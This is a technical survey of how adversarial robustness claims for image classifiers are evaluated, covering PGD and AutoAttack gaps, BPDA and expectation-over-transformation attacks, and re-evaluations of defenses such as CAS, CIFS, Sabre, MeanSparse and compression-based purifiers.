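They regard the steady lead across attack strengths as evidence of a stable improvement in robustness. They also point to AutoAttack, under which A3 beat its base network in all 18 combinations, by 0.87 to 4.26 points, and had the highest accuracy of the eight methods in 16. With the hard-threshold mask, A3 kept 2.55 points of its 3.00-point gain on the ResNet-18, so most of the gain does not depend on the smooth mask.

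The gap between A3's gains under PGD and AutoAttack also varies a lot. With TRADES training, A3 gained 3.51 points under PGD-20 and 2.29 under AutoAttack on the same kind of network. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images from 200 ImageNet classes, the two gains were close, and the AutoAttack gain was larger in two of six cases. The paper has no results for full ImageNet. The AutoAttack results are good evidence that training with A3 helps, but the 58.66% is a poor estimate of the network's robustness.

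### Why passing the checks is weak evidence

The first two checks can detect an attack that makes no progress, but they are much less likely to detect one that makes progress in a poor direction. Extending PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered A3's accuracy by 1.65 points, as the first check requires, yet changing the loss lowered it by several points more. The budget check has a similar weakness, because a large enough change will make almost any network misclassify, even if the direction is poor.

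The third check is easy to pass if the black-box attack is weak. On the standard adversarially trained network in Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack left accuracy almost nine points higher than targeted APGD did. A module could therefore make the gradient attacks miss errors on about 8% of the images, and accuracy would still be higher under Square Attack.

Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list of warning signs might not cover every case, but later researchers turned it into a pass-or-fail test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) notes this caution and objects to the test. Its counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds noise inside the network. It shows none of the five usual signs but is vulnerable to attacks that average gradients over many random draws. The four training recipes whose robustness PGD overestimated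 most in Ma and colleagues' tests also passed the checks.

A differentiable formula is not enough either. Leaving out its random terms, A3's mask for a channel with score z is

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/0.1)).

The slope of this curve is 2.5 at z = 0 but only about 0.0005 at z = 1. An attack can always compute a gradient through the mask, but unless a channel's score is near zero, the gradient is too small to be much help in switching that channel on or off. The full formula also adds random numbers to the scores. If this noise is still added at test time, an attacker should average gradients over it as well.

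Three further attacks would help test A3's claimed gain. The easiest is PGD with a loss that rescales the logits, which would test whether the network's lower confidence is the problem. An evaluator could also make adversarial images with the module switched off and test them with it on, since both versions share the same weights. The third attack would target the mask scores so that the module weakens the channels that support the correct class. The evaluator would combine all the results image by image and test the base network equally thoroughly. If A3's accuracy fell below the base network's, the results would no longer support the claimed gain. If A3 still led by about three points, the claim would be much stronger, although only a certificate could prove it.

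### CAS and CIFS under later tests

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the CAS module with an unusually long list of tests. A small auxiliary classifier inside the module predicts a class from the channel averages. The module then multiplies each channel by the classifier's weight for that channel and the predicted class. If an attacker fools the auxiliary classifier, the module strengthens the wrong channels.

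For a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, the module raised accuracy from 46.50% to 48.88% under PGD-20, and from 41.90% to 44.74% under AutoAttack at the end of training. When Bai and colleagues increased the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 32/255, accuracy fell from 79.15% to 2.48%, which they took as proof that the defense did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

Another of their results looks more like a warning. CAS raised accuracy under NAttack, a query-based attack, from 45.05% to 83.32%, only about three points below clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues attributed this to NAttack's margin-like objective, which they said channel suppression can "effectively" block. But blocking an attack's objective does not remove the errors that the attack is designed to find.

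Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, tested CAS again while developing their own module. They trained a ResNet-18 with two CAS modules and attacked a weighted combination of the final output's loss and the auxiliary classifiers' losses. Bai and colleagues had used one fixed weighting, but here the attacker could try several. These are the accuracies under PGD-100:

| What the attack targets | Accuracy with CAS |
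|---|---|
| Final output only | 88.24% |
| Final output and both auxiliary classifiers, equal total weight | 56.02% |
| Both auxiliary classifiers only | 46.55% |
| First auxiliary classifier only | 43.22% |

The first figure is higher than the network's clean accuracy of 86.73%, so this attack raised the classifier's accuracy. The last figure is lower than the 44.72% that Yan and colleagues measured without CAS. The errors were easy to find once the attack targeted the part of the system that controls the channels.

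Three research groups have now measured CAS with AutoAttack or part of it:

| Test | Without CAS | With CAS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, end of training | 41.90% | 44.74% | +2.84 |
| Bai and colleagues, best checkpoint | 46.58% | 47.40% | +0.82 |
| Yan and colleagues | 44.00% | 42.70% | −1.30 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 44.28% | 43.40% | −0.88 |

The later groups trained their own networks, so differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. Yan and colleagues also ran only Auto-PGD and Square Attack, on 2,000 images. Still, neither group could reproduce the original gain.

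The results for CIFS were similar. It weights each channel by how strongly it supports the two most likely classes, rather than only the predicted class. The CIFS paper let the attacker choose among several weightings of the losses, a stronger test than CAS had received. It reported a gain from 44.72% to 48.70% under PGD-100 and from 44.00% to 46.20% under a shortened AutoAttack. In Gonçalves and colleagues' table, CIFS loses 0.63 points under the full AutoAttack.

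The original CIFS paper also gives reason for caution, because its gain of about four points under PGD-100 was measured at the end of training, when the base network had already lost some robustness through overfitting. At each network's best point in training, the ResNet-18 scored 49.47% without CIFS and 49.76% with it, and a larger WideResNet scored higher without CIFS. CIFS may well reduce overfitting, but stopping training earlier would give nearly the same benefit on the ResNet-18.

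### K-winners-take-all

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposed an activation that deliberately causes sudden jumps in the network's output, which make gradients useless to an attacker. The paper reported 50.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

The defense's original black-box tests relied on transfer attacks, which are often weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) first tried PGD with 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. Plots of the logits around an image showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%. The gradient at any point describes only the flat stretch containing that point.

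They therefore computed gradients at 20,000 random points around the current image and followed the average, which approximates the overall slope across many jumps. Over 100 steps, this takes two million gradient computations per image. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, so the adversarially trained model was far less robust with k-winners-take-all than it would have been without it. Bai and colleagues measured a smaller fall with their own version of the defense, from 50.72% under PGD-20 to 16.72% under an averaged attack.

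AutoAttack found many of these errors but not all of them. It measured 18.50% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, which was clear reason to doubt the reported 50.0%, but 18.50% was still much too high.

### How to read the gap

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that a truly robust model should not lose much accuracy when the attack gets stronger. No fixed number of points counts as "much", because the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy also depends on the PGD settings and on how the network was trained. For ordinary adversarial training, the gap is 4.84 points in Gonçalves and colleagues' results but 0.87 in Ma and colleagues'. The right comparison is with the base model's gap under the same attacks. A3's gap of 11.38 points is suspicious mainly because its base network's gap is less than half that.

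If a component widens the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy, the PGD gain is weak evidence of robustness, and the AutoAttack gain is the better provisional estimate. If accuracy rises under PGD and falls under AutoAttack, as with CAS and CIFS, the results don't support a claim of improved robustness. A column in the results table for an attack with a margin loss or more steps may then show why PGD failed. An ablation that reports only PGD accuracy can't show which parts of a defense improve robustness.

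A small gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is weaker evidence than a large one. If a component hides errors in 10% of the images from both attacks, both accuracies rise by ten points and the gap stays the same. It is plausible that both would miss the same errors, because AutoAttack's strongest attacks are versions of PGD that follow gradients through the same component and measure progress by the same final output. FPCM's gap of 3.78 points is smaller than its base network's, but that alone doesn't show whether FPCM removed errors or hid them from both attacks.

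Close agreement between attacks can be misleading when they share a target. When Yan and colleagues attacked only the final output of their CAS network, accuracy was 88.24% under PGD-100 and 88.52% under the C&W attack. Both figures are about 45 points higher than the accuracy under the same kind of attack aimed at the first auxiliary classifier.

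## Preprocessing that blocks gradients, and how attacks get through it

CAS misled PGD because the attack followed the gradient of the wrong output. Many other preprocessing defenses stop PGD by leaving it with no gradient. The attack then returns images that barely differ from the originals, so the defended system looks almost as accurate under attack as without one. Attackers have had a general way around such preprocessing since 2018, and it has also erased the apparent gains of MeanSparse, one of the highest-ranked plug-in defenses on RobustBench.

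### Why rounding stops PGD

Bit-depth reduction to eight levels rounds each color value to the nearest of 0, 36, 73, 109 and so on up to 255. Values of 95, 96 and 97 all become 109. Because small changes to the input leave the output unchanged, the derivative is zero except at the boundaries between levels, where the output jumps and has no derivative.

For a defense g and a classifier f, the chain rule gives the gradient that PGD needs:

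∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), with z = g(x).

J_g(x) is the matrix of derivatives of g's outputs with respect to its inputs. If g rounds every value, this matrix is zero, and so is its product with the classifier's gradient. Every step is then α · sign(0) = 0, so PGD stays at its starting point, as it does on Neural level sets, and the measured robust accuracy stays close to clean accuracy. More steps, larger steps and restarts make almost no difference. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks also need gradients, so only Square Attack can make progress.

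Adversarial examples still exist after rounding. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can lower a color value of 96 to 88, which rounds to 73 instead of 109. The classifier's input therefore changes by 36, more than four times the budget. If color values were spread evenly over the range, about 44% of them would be close enough to a rounding boundary for the attacker to push them across it, and rounding would erase the attacker's changes to the other 56%.

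### BPDA step by step

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around the missing gradient by treating the defense differently in the two halves of the computation. The forward pass, which computes the prediction, uses the real defense. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, uses a smooth stand-in. For rounding, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

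```
x_adv = x + random noise within the budget
repeat for the chosen number of steps:
    z = g(x_adv)                         # forward: the real defense
    v = gradient of L(f(z), y) at z      # the classifier's own gradient
    d = v                                # backward: identity instead of g
    x_adv = x_adv + α · sign(d)
    x_adv = projection of x_adv onto the budget and valid range
    if f(g(x_adv)) is not y:             # check on the real defense
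        record a success
```

Suppose a color value starts at 96, each step is 2, and lowering the value would raise the classifier's loss. Ordinary PGD would leave the value at 96, but the attack moves it to 94 and then 92, both of which still round to 109. The third step reaches 90, which rounds to 73, so the classifier receives a much darker value.

The identity works as a stand-in because rounding returns values close to its input. Athalye and colleagues, who introduced BPDA, note that each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. They also found that the real defense has to stay in the forward pass. When they used the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was optimized against a model without the real defense, and it failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another.

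The identity is a poor stand-in when the defense changes the image a lot. A generative model that redraws an image may spread the effect of one input pixel over a whole region, which the identity ignores. It can't be used at all if the output has a different format from the input, as with thermometer encoding. In such cases, the evaluator can write a smooth formula that approximates the defense or train a network s to imitate it. The line for d in the pseudocode then becomes

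d = J_s(x_adv)ᵀ · v.

A successful BPDA attack is conclusive even if the stand-in is crude, because the evaluator checks every adversarial image on the real system. But an attack may fail simply because the stand-in was bad.

### The 2018 study and the defenses that followed

Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA for a study of nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference. They describe three ways a defense can obfuscate gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because a step has no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients vary with the defense's random choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink toward zero or grow out of control over very long computations, such as an optimization loop.

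The table gives accuracy under their attacks. For defenses that their designers also combined with adversarial training, it shows the accuracy of the defense alone. A budget of 0.031 is about 8/255. MNIST is a set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits.

| Defense | Test | Gradient problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
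| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | None found | 47% |
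| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | None found | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues report that they completely circumvented six of these and partly circumvented the seventh, Defense-GAN. One of the six, local intrinsic dimensionality, is a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its designers did not intend it as a defense.

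PixelDefend, an early purifier, uses a generative model to replace the image with a more probable one nearby. Its designers reported 46% accuracy and dismissed attacks on the complete system as too difficult and compute-intensive, because the gradient would have to pass through a very long chain of operations. BPDA avoids differentiating through that chain, and it reduced accuracy to 9%. When Athalye and colleagues put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier, it added no robustness.

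Defense-GAN replaces an image with the closest one its generator can produce. For this kind of defense, Athalye and colleagues suggest searching only among images that the preprocessing g would leave unchanged. They write the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then optimize z, which removes g from the gradient computation. They found adversarial images among the generator's outputs, which a perfect Defense-GAN would leave unchanged. The real one finds the closest image only approximately, so it altered them. A separate BPDA attack succeeded on 45% of images, which accounts for the 55% in the table.

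Later that year, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) tested two more preprocessing defenses. Pixel Deflection randomly replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then removes the resulting noise. The High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser cleans the image with a trained network. Both fell to 0% accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 4/255, which is smaller than the budgets in their original papers.

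Attacking Pixel Deflection required BPDA for the replacement step. The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, so PGD broke it without any special technique once the attack included it in the gradient computation. Its designers had claimed security only against attackers unaware of the defense. Athalye and Carlini point out that Carlini and Wagner had earlier defined this "oblivious" attacker as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defenses failed even against it.

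### Sabre and the wrong stand-in

BPDA can also hide a weakness, as it did with Sabre, a filter presented at a major security conference in 2024. Sabre's designers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at 8/255. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the result to one line of the evaluation code, which wrapped the filter in BPDA and so replaced its useful gradient with the identity. When Carlini removed the wrapper, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

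The designers then changed the code three times, and each new version had a different problem with its gradient:

| Version | What misled the attack | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unnecessary BPDA around a differentiable filter | Remove it | 0% |
| Second | Rounding function with a gradient in the wrong direction | Add BPDA | 0% |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels inside the filter | Skip the rounding when computing the attack | 0% |
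| Fourth | Gradient steps that made the model more accurate | Reverse the steps | 4% |

The result for the second version comes from a model that Carlini trained with the designers' code, because the designers had not yet released their own model.

The third version is the case described at the start of this section. With rounding in place, PGD made no progress and the system appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. Carlini computed the adversarial images without rounding, then tested them with rounding restored and measured 0% robust accuracy.

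The second version had a subtler fault. Its rounding function was meant to be differentiable, and the code computed, up to a change of scale,

r(x) = floor(x) − c·x, plus 1 if x is in the upper half of the interval between two whole numbers,

where c is a small positive constant. The output rises in jumps, as rounding should, but between the jumps it slopes slightly downward. The derivative is −c almost everywhere. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny negative slope sends every full-sized step in the wrong direction. A check for missing or zero gradients would have found nothing wrong. Carlini calls it "the single most extreme form of gradient masking" he had ever seen.

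Rounding to two levels offered some protection on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. The MNIST budget of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past the midpoint of 0.5, so rounding removes the change. Attacks on the second version of Sabre succeeded for 21% of MNIST images, but earlier research had reported a 13% success rate against rounding alone. With eleven levels instead of two, the attack succeeded on every image. Photographs contain many intermediate values, so the MNIST result is weak evidence of robustness on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

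Sabre's original paper contained signs that its evaluation was flawed. It reported 92.66% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image gray. On a speech dataset, accuracy was higher under 20 steps of PGD (95.68%) than without an attack (83.57%). Carlini gave GPT-4 a published evaluation checklist and pictures of these results, and it correctly identified both results as impossible or suspicious.

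After Sabre, an evaluator can't treat BPDA as a safe default. If the defense has a derivative, the evaluator should run the attack with the real gradient and again with at least one substitute for it, and count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse applies an operation much like rounding inside the network instead of to the image. It takes a trained model and adds an operator next to the activation functions, with no retraining. For each channel, the designers measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the feature values on training images. They choose a threshold T, a fixed multiple of σ, and compute

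m(a) = μ if |a − μ| ≤ T, and m(a) = a otherwise.

If μ is 1.0 and T is 0.2, for example, feature values of 0.9 and 1.15 both become 1.0, while 1.3 stays as it is. The idea is that small variations around the mean matter little for classifying ordinary images but give an attacker many small changes to add up. Removing them should barely reduce clean accuracy, and on the CIFAR-10 leader it falls only from 93.68% to 93.60%.

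The derivative of m is zero inside the band around the mean and one outside it, and the output jumps by T at the band's edges. PGD and AutoAttack therefore still get a gradient, but it leaves out every feature that is currently inside its band. In the example, raising a feature from 1.15 to 1.21 would make the output jump from 1.0 to 1.21, which might be enough to change the prediction, but the derivative at 1.15 is zero. Because the overall gradient is not zero, the attack doesn't visibly stall as it does with rounding, and MeanSparse meets RobustBench's conditions.

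The designers reported record accuracies under AutoAttack on all three of the main ℓ∞ leaderboards. Lower figures have since replaced them:

| Test | Base model under AutoAttack | MeanSparse under AutoAttack | MeanSparse, lowest listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

RobustBench attributes the CIFAR-10 figure in the last column to both versions of APGD combined with BPDA, and does the same for CIFAR-100. The ImageNet figure comes from the model tables of Croce and colleagues, which don't specify the attack. But their CIFAR-10 table lists the BPDA result, so the ImageNet figure probably comes from a similar attack.

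In each row, a gain of 1.5 to 2.6 points has become a deficit of less than one point. Two more MeanSparse models in the same tables score slightly below their base models. A ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet scores 58.22% against 58.48%, and a CIFAR-10 model for ℓ2 attacks scores 84.33% against 84.97%.

Ordinary PGD would have given the same false impression as AutoAttack. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) ran ten steps of PGD on the leading ImageNet models for another purpose. At 4/255, robust accuracy was 65.12% for the Swin-L network with MeanSparse and 61.94% for its base model. At 8/255, the apparent gain was more than six points.

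There is therefore no longer evidence that MeanSparse improves robustness, but the small deficits don't prove that it does harm, because all these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the difference between 73.71% and 73.10% is 61 images out of 10,000. Where the attack succeeded only against the MeanSparse version, an evaluator could try the same adversarial images on the base model. Any that fooled it too would shrink the difference.

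A real gain is still unlikely for at least one model, the RaWideResNet-70-16. Its best known accuracy with MeanSparse is 68.94%, so MeanSparse could only have helped if the base model's true robust accuracy were below that, more than two points under its AutoAttack score of 71.07%. The largest such correction so far among the plain adversarially trained networks on that leaderboard is 0.13 points. MeanSparse could also plausibly do slight harm because, like rounding, it erases changes that stay inside the band but magnifies those that cross its edge.

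### Compression as a defense

Lossy compression is another old idea for removing an attacker's changes. The defense compresses and decompresses the image before passing it to the classifier. JPEG uses fixed rules that include rounding, and newer methods use trained networks. Some of these networks are trained to reproduce the original pixels as closely as possible. Others are also trained for realism, meaning that the reconstructed images should be statistically similar to natural ones. If compression has removed the exact texture of a tree's leaves, a realistic decoder generates plausible leaves instead of leaving a blur.

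Räber and colleagues tested whether such defenses withstand attacks designed for them, and whether realism makes a difference. Hyperprior is a compression network trained for accurate pixels, HiFiC is a related one trained for realism, and CRDR has an adjustable realism setting. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with an undefended ResNet-50 as the classifier and a budget of 4/255. The learned stand-in was a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, which they trained to imitate each compressor. The attack using it ran for 100 steps, and the others ran for ten.

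| Defense | No attack | Attack on the classifier alone | PGD through the defense | BPDA, identity | BPDA, learned stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

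No single attack method works best against every defense. PGD through Hyperprior left accuracy slightly above its clean value, but the learned stand-in brought it below 1%. Against HiFiC and CRDR, the real gradient lowered accuracy clearly more than either stand-in. For CRDR with high realism, testing with only the identity stand-in would have given a robust accuracy of 56.36%, over 20 points higher than with the real gradient. Attacks on the classifier alone, which the paper calls black-box, make four of the five defenses look nearly unbreakable.

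Räber and colleagues then asked whether CRDR's remaining accuracy might come from gradient masking, their term for gradients that hide existing errors. One of their tests has a useful control. They replaced Hyperprior's gradient with a random vector and ran 400 steps of PGD. Accuracy at 4/255 was 79.22% with the random vector and 78.92% with the real gradient, so the real gradient carried almost no usable information. CRDR behaved differently, because longer attacks through its real gradient kept finding more errors:

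| PGD steps at 4/255 | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

They also raised the budget to 16/255, where 400 attack steps reduced accuracy to 1.30% with high realism. They then measured how much the loss fluctuates around an attacked image. Its standard deviation was 0.054 for the classifier alone, 0.334 with low realism and 0.316 with high realism. The compressor makes the loss much more uneven, but increasing the realism doesn't add to the unevenness. Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking can't explain the advantage of realistic reconstructions.

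The advantage of high realism looks solid. Higher clean accuracy explains some of it, but not all. Of the images classified correctly before the attack, about 31% are still classified correctly after 400 steps with high realism, compared with 17% with low realism.

The claim that masking plays no part is harder to accept. In a further test, the attacker kept the high-realism defense in the forward pass but took gradients from the same compressor at another realism setting. At 8/255 this lowered accuracy from 23.92% to 21.18%, so an attack using the defense's own gradients misses some errors. Repeated compression gives a similar result. Earlier research by some of the same people suggested that compressing an image many times strengthens the defense. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy was 67.92% when the gradient passed through all 50 rounds but 7.10% when it passed through only one, close to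 the 5.50% for a defense with a single round. The strongest attack on repeated CRDR also computed gradients through fewer rounds than the defense used. Räber and colleagues acknowledge that CRDR still masks gradients to some degree.

The number of steps also changes how CRDR compares with other defenses. Under ten steps of PGD at 4/255, the paper reports 35.88% robust accuracy for CRDR and 33.20% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Under 400 steps, CRDR drops to 19.22%, ten points below the 29.22% that the RobustBench tables list for what appears to be the same adversarially trained network. That network's clean accuracy is almost the same as CRDR's.

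CRDR also does not help a classifier that is already robust. Räber and colleagues placed it in front of 11 leading ImageNet models from RobustBench and attacked the complete systems with PGD. Accuracy fell for every model, both without an attack and at all three attack budgets they tried. At 4/255, the accuracy of the Swin-L network that served as MeanSparse's base model dropped from 61.94% to 57.04%. Räber and colleagues suggest that compression may discard details that robust models rely on, or that these models fit uncompressed ImageNet images too closely, but they did not test either explanation.

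## Randomized defenses, averaged gradients and repeated attempts

BPDA supplies a gradient for preprocessing that has none. A defense that crops, resizes or adds noise at random usually has a gradient, but it changes on every run. The reported robust accuracy therefore depends on how many random draws the attack averaged the gradient over and how many attempts the evaluator allowed.

### Why one gradient misleads

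Random resizing and padding, one of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, scales a 299 by 299 photograph to a random size between 200 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame padded with zeros. PGD computes its gradient for one size and position, but the system draws new ones when it classifies the altered image, so the attacker's changes reach different parts of the classifier's input. A step that raised the loss for the first draw may lower it for the second.

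Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single gradient with an average over N independent draws r₁, …, r_N:

average gradient = (1/N) × the sum over j of ∇ₓ L(f(g(x, rⱼ)), y).

PGD then follows the sign of this average. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the method to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints, with the viewpoint as the random draw.

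Averaging N gradients divides the variance by N, so an attacker needs four times as many draws to halve the typical error. Suppose the true average gradient for one color value is +0.1, and single gradients are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single draw has the right sign only 58% of the time. The average of 10 draws has the right sign 74% of the time, rising to 86% with 30 draws and 98% with 100.

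### How many draws are enough

*Stochastic Security* (2020) puts the usual number of draws per gradient at about 10 to 30, and the rand version of AutoAttack uses 20. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) used up to 128 on CIFAR-10. Too few draws can inflate robust accuracy. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the number from one to ten in a 20-step PGD attack, and the accuracy of four diffusion purifiers fell by 12 to 13 points.

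However, the second attack also used ten times as many gradients. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, asked whether the averaging itself was necessary. They repeated published EOT attacks with only one draw per step, adjusting the step size and the number of steps:

| Defense | Published attack (steps × draws) | Success | One draw per step | Success |
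|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 steps | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 steps | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 steps | 100% |
| Detector based on random noise | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 steps | 96.1% |

Ordinary PGD nearly matched EOT in every row, and in the first three it used at most a tenth as many gradients. Each PGD step uses a new random draw, so a long run of small steps already averages out much of the randomness. These defenses had looked immune to standard attacks mainly because nobody had tuned those attacks well.

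EOT does help when a defense is more random. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet images with color values scaled from 0 to 1. With 1,000 gradients per image, a targeted attack succeeded on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps with ten draws each, and on 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each.

Even a precise average gradient may not be the best direction for an attack to follow. The defense BaRT applies a random selection from 25 kinds of transformation, each with random settings. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that plain EOT was a poor test of this kind of defense even when every transformation was differentiable, and developed a stronger attack. EOT looks for one change to the image that works across all draws, which is harder than fooling the system on a draw known in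 advance. When Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact noise that a purifier would use, the purifier's accuracy fell from 47.27% to 16.80%. An attacker would need a leaked or predictable random seed to do this in practice.

No single number of draws suits every defense. An evaluator can double the number and check whether accuracy falls, as with PGD steps.

### One trial, the worst of several, or a majority

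Suppose an attack has produced an image that the system misclassifies on 20% of random draws. An evaluator could score this image in three ways:

- **One trial.** The system classifies the image once. It fails with a probability of 20%.
- **Worst case over N trials.** The image counts as a failure if any trial goes wrong. With ten trials, the probability is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.
- **Majority vote over N trials.** The system classifies the image N times and outputs the most common class. The probability that six or more votes out of ten are wrong is only 0.6%.

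The last figure excludes ties. Exactly five votes are wrong 2.6% of the time, so an odd number of votes is safer. The correct class can also win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several classes.

The three scores respond very differently to the chance of error in a single trial:

| Chance of error per trial | At least one error in ten | Six or more errors in ten |
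|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | below 0.01% |
| 20% | 89% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% |
| 80% | nearly 100% | 97% |

Voting over repeated runs of a randomized defense almost eliminates rare errors but makes frequent ones more likely. An attacker who faces a vote therefore has to raise the chance of error on a single run above about one half, while an attacker with unlimited retries only needs that chance to be above zero.

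A one-trial score can't be converted into either of the others without more information. Suppose a defense has 80% robust accuracy in one trial. If every image fails on 20% of draws, only about 11% of images survive ten trials. If instead a fifth of the images always fail and the rest never do, 80% survive. Kassis and colleagues similarly object to averaging over all trials and images because the average doesn't distinguish many slightly unreliable images from a few that always fail.

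The right score depends on what the attacker can do after a failed attempt. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that a single evaluation understates the risk from resubmitted images. For a login screen, the number of trials should match the number of attempts the system allows before blocking the user. With a limit of three, the image in the example, which has a 20% chance of error per attempt, gets through 49% of the time. A spammer can resend the image indefinitely and would need five attempts on average, so that chance of error is nearly as bad as certain failure for a spam filter that runs a random defense once per message. If the filter took a ten-way vote on each message, the average would rise to more than 150 attempts, ignoring ties.

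*Stochastic Security* argues that a fair evaluation must use the average prediction over many draws, and that one unlucky draw shouldn't count as a successful attack. This is reasonable if the deployed system also averages. If it runs only once per image, the averaged score describes a different system, whose computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of predictions averaged. The appendix to Gao and colleagues' paper gives typical numbers of predictions per image: one for defenses with little randomness, 30 for random cropping, and 500 or more for the most random defenses.

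Clean accuracy should be scored the same way as robust accuracy. If a randomized defense misclassifies an unaltered image in 2% of trials, it will misclassify that image at least once in ten trials 18% of the time. Comparing one-trial clean accuracy with worst-of-ten robust accuracy would wrongly attribute those errors to the attack.

### The fault in AutoAttack's rand version

The rand version of AutoAttack averages its gradients but accepts an image as adversarial if the system misclassifies it in a single evaluation, even if the system would classify it correctly on most other draws. Liu and colleagues traced an error in the attack's results to this rule. The attack can stop at an image with a 10% chance of error when further searching might have found one with a 60% chance. It can even return the unaltered photograph if the system happened to misclassify it at the start. When the evaluator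 later tests these images with new random draws, the system classifies many of them correctly, and the defense looks more robust than it is.

The DiffPure paper had already reported cases in which AutoAttack's rand version was less effective than the standard version, which is meant for deterministic models.

Liu and colleagues changed the program to evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. They describe the drop as up to 10 points. Under an attack budget of 8/255, accuracy on three CIFAR-10 purifiers fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, from 57.81% to 46.88%, and from 50.20% to 40.62%. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the drops ranged from 0.6 to 6.5 points.

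The repaired scores were within about four points of those from 20-step PGD with ten draws per step, which took a fifth of the time on the purifier that was timed. A published "AutoAttack (rand)" figure from the original code is therefore probably too high, by an amount that depends on how much the defense's predictions vary between draws.

### When randomness stops helping

Gao and colleagues argue that adding more randomness makes an attack harder only while the classifier's predictions depend on the random draw. If a classifier gives the same answer for every random version of an image, it is invariant to the defense, and an adversarial image that fools it without the defense will also fool it after any of the random transformations. But designers usually want this invariance, because a classifier whose answers vary from draw to draw also makes mistakes on clean images. They obtain it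 by training the classifier on randomly transformed images or by taking a majority vote over several draws.

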